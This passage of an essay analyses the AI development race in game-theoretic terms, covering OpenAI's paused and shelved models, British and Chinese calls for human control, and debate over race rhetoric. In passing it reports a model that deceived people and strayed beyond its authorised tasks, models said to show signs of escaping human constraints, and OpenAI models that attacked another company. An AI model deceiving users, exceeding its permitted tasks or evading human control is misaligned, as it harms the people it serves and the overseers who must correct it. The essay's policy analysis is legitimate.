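Companies have also held back without waiting for their rivals. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. OpenAI says the pause hurt it competitively. Its new monitoring uses about 20 percent more computing power, according to Constantin. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, saying the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

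A selfish developer in the prisoner's dilemma version of the race would have released the model, so these decisions suggest that OpenAI was not playing that game. Its leaders may care about the danger, or they may have expected rivals to be careful too. A less flattering possibility is that they held the model back because one that deceives its users and strays from its tasks is a bad product. Releasing it soon after the Hugging Face incident could also have led to lawsuits and regulatory action, so the incident may have reduced OpenAI's payoff for releasing the model from 4 to 2.

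The pause in releases was also short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company can shelve one version for safety reasons and still race to the next, and it isn't clear how much time OpenAI lost.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Reuters report, argues for a rule requiring all developers to document their safety measures before continuing any major post-training run. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for "collective action among frontier labs" together with government measures that change the incentives.

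### London and Beijing

Other governments have begun to use the race as a reason to negotiate. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants to use this role to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Independent checks could help governments trust each other, but none of the four subjects is a limit on the speed of AI development. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain too seems to prefer not to act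 alone.

*Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay in November titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

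The essay matters because, in the model of Roussel and colleagues, governments that fear a loss of control enough stop preferring to race. An American official who believed that Chinese leaders held this view would have less reason to fear that restraint would be one-sided. But a publisher gives up nothing by printing an essay, and an official who distrusts Beijing could read it as an attempt to slow the Americans down. Pipes and Garthoff disagreed in the same way about Soviet writings on nuclear war. Governments can settle such disagreements only by watching each other, which is harder with AI because a training run is easier to hide than a radar station.

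### Does talk of a race create one?

Some researchers think leaders should stop talking about a race. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for this in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They warned that, apart from the dangers of a race itself, talk of one could encourage people to cut corners on safety even if nobody was racing yet. They also worried about the power a winner would hold, and suggested describing AI instead as a shared effort to solve problems that all countries face. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was sprinting to build AGI, although American officials and company leaders increasingly spoke as if it were.

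The worry is that claiming a rival is racing can make it true. If an American official says that China is sprinting to develop AI, and the United States responds by loosening its rules and restricting chip exports, Chinese officials may see a rival trying to win and spend more on AI. The American official can then point to that spending as proof. Both countries end up in a race that neither had started, even though everyone responded sensibly to what they saw.

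Race talk can make players rush in a stag hunt or when they are conditional cooperators, but it makes no difference to selfish players in a prisoner's dilemma, who rush whatever anyone says. People who disagree about whether race talk is dangerous may therefore disagree less about language than about whether the rival would hold back if it felt safe.

One answer to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it. Amodei clearly believes this about authoritarian states, and it is hard to deny about the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, staff and investors without needing officials to persuade them. Paul Scharre took a middle position in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that military competition in AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race, but that countries which feared falling behind could still cut corners on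 testing and field unsafe systems. If he is right, dropping the phrase "arms race" would describe the competition more accurately but leave much of the danger in place.

Another answer is that silence can't solve the problem because it doesn't change each firm's expectation that its rivals will press ahead. Amodei's evaluators and OpenAI's shared thresholds are attempts to change that expectation, and nobody could have proposed either without first describing the trap. American and Soviet experts also had to talk about their arms race for years before their governments limited part of it.

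Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh objected to presenting AI as a contest that one side must win. They did not object to discussing races, which their own paper analyzes. The American AI Action Plan presents AI as such a contest, and so, in part, do the essays in which Amodei asks everyone to slow down. Company leaders can warn about a racing trap without promising anyone victory, but those who need to persuade investors and ministers have reasons to do both.

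Amodei is trying to create the opposite self-fulfilling prophecy with his race to the top. If companies believe that their rivals are about to become more careful, and that they'll lose recruits by lagging behind, they may become more careful themselves. Altman's quick promise to match Anthropic's evaluators fits this account. He may also have wanted to avoid the embarrassment of refusing, since OpenAI's own models had attacked another company a few weeks earlier.

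### Why the record can't show cause

The statements don't show that race analysis made Anthropic drop its promise in February or made the company leaders cooperate in September. Anthropic described essentially the same collective action problem both times, so that analysis can't explain why the company changed direction. Between the two dates, AI progress sped up, the Hugging Face incident frightened people, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the market.

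In its February policy, Anthropic promised to delay if it had a clear lead. Seven months later, when Karpf considered it the winner, it asked for a slower race. The company may have changed its position because it was keeping to its principles, or because it favors restraint only when it is ahead.

Leaders may also cite the race to justify what they already wanted to do. A chief executive who sincerely fears that pausing would let a careless rival shape the future would publish much the same statement as one who wants more revenue and needs a respectable reason to drop an expensive promise. The race argument suits the second executive because it lets a company describe its own defection as responsible and blame it on someone else. A call for coordination can also serve private interests, since the executive who makes it appears careful and needn't do anything until everybody agrees.

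The public record is also one-sided. Lawyers and publicists review the policies and essays that companies publish, and companies rarely announce that they considered hurrying and decided against it. No one can compare Anthropic with an identical company whose leaders had never heard of the prisoner's dilemma. Officials in the Trump administration already wanted less regulation for reasons unrelated to China, so they might have written a similar plan without presenting it as a race.

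Better evidence could still come from the antitrust case, if it goes far enough for the plaintiffs to obtain internal messages showing what executives expected of their rivals before they made their decisions, rather than what they said afterwards. Anthropic's conditional promises will also be tested if its competitors produce strong evidence that their most capable models are safe. If Anthropic then delays a model that falls short of their standard, its leaders probably meant what they wrote about collective action. If it finds a reason to go ahead, competition was probably never what kept it from delaying.
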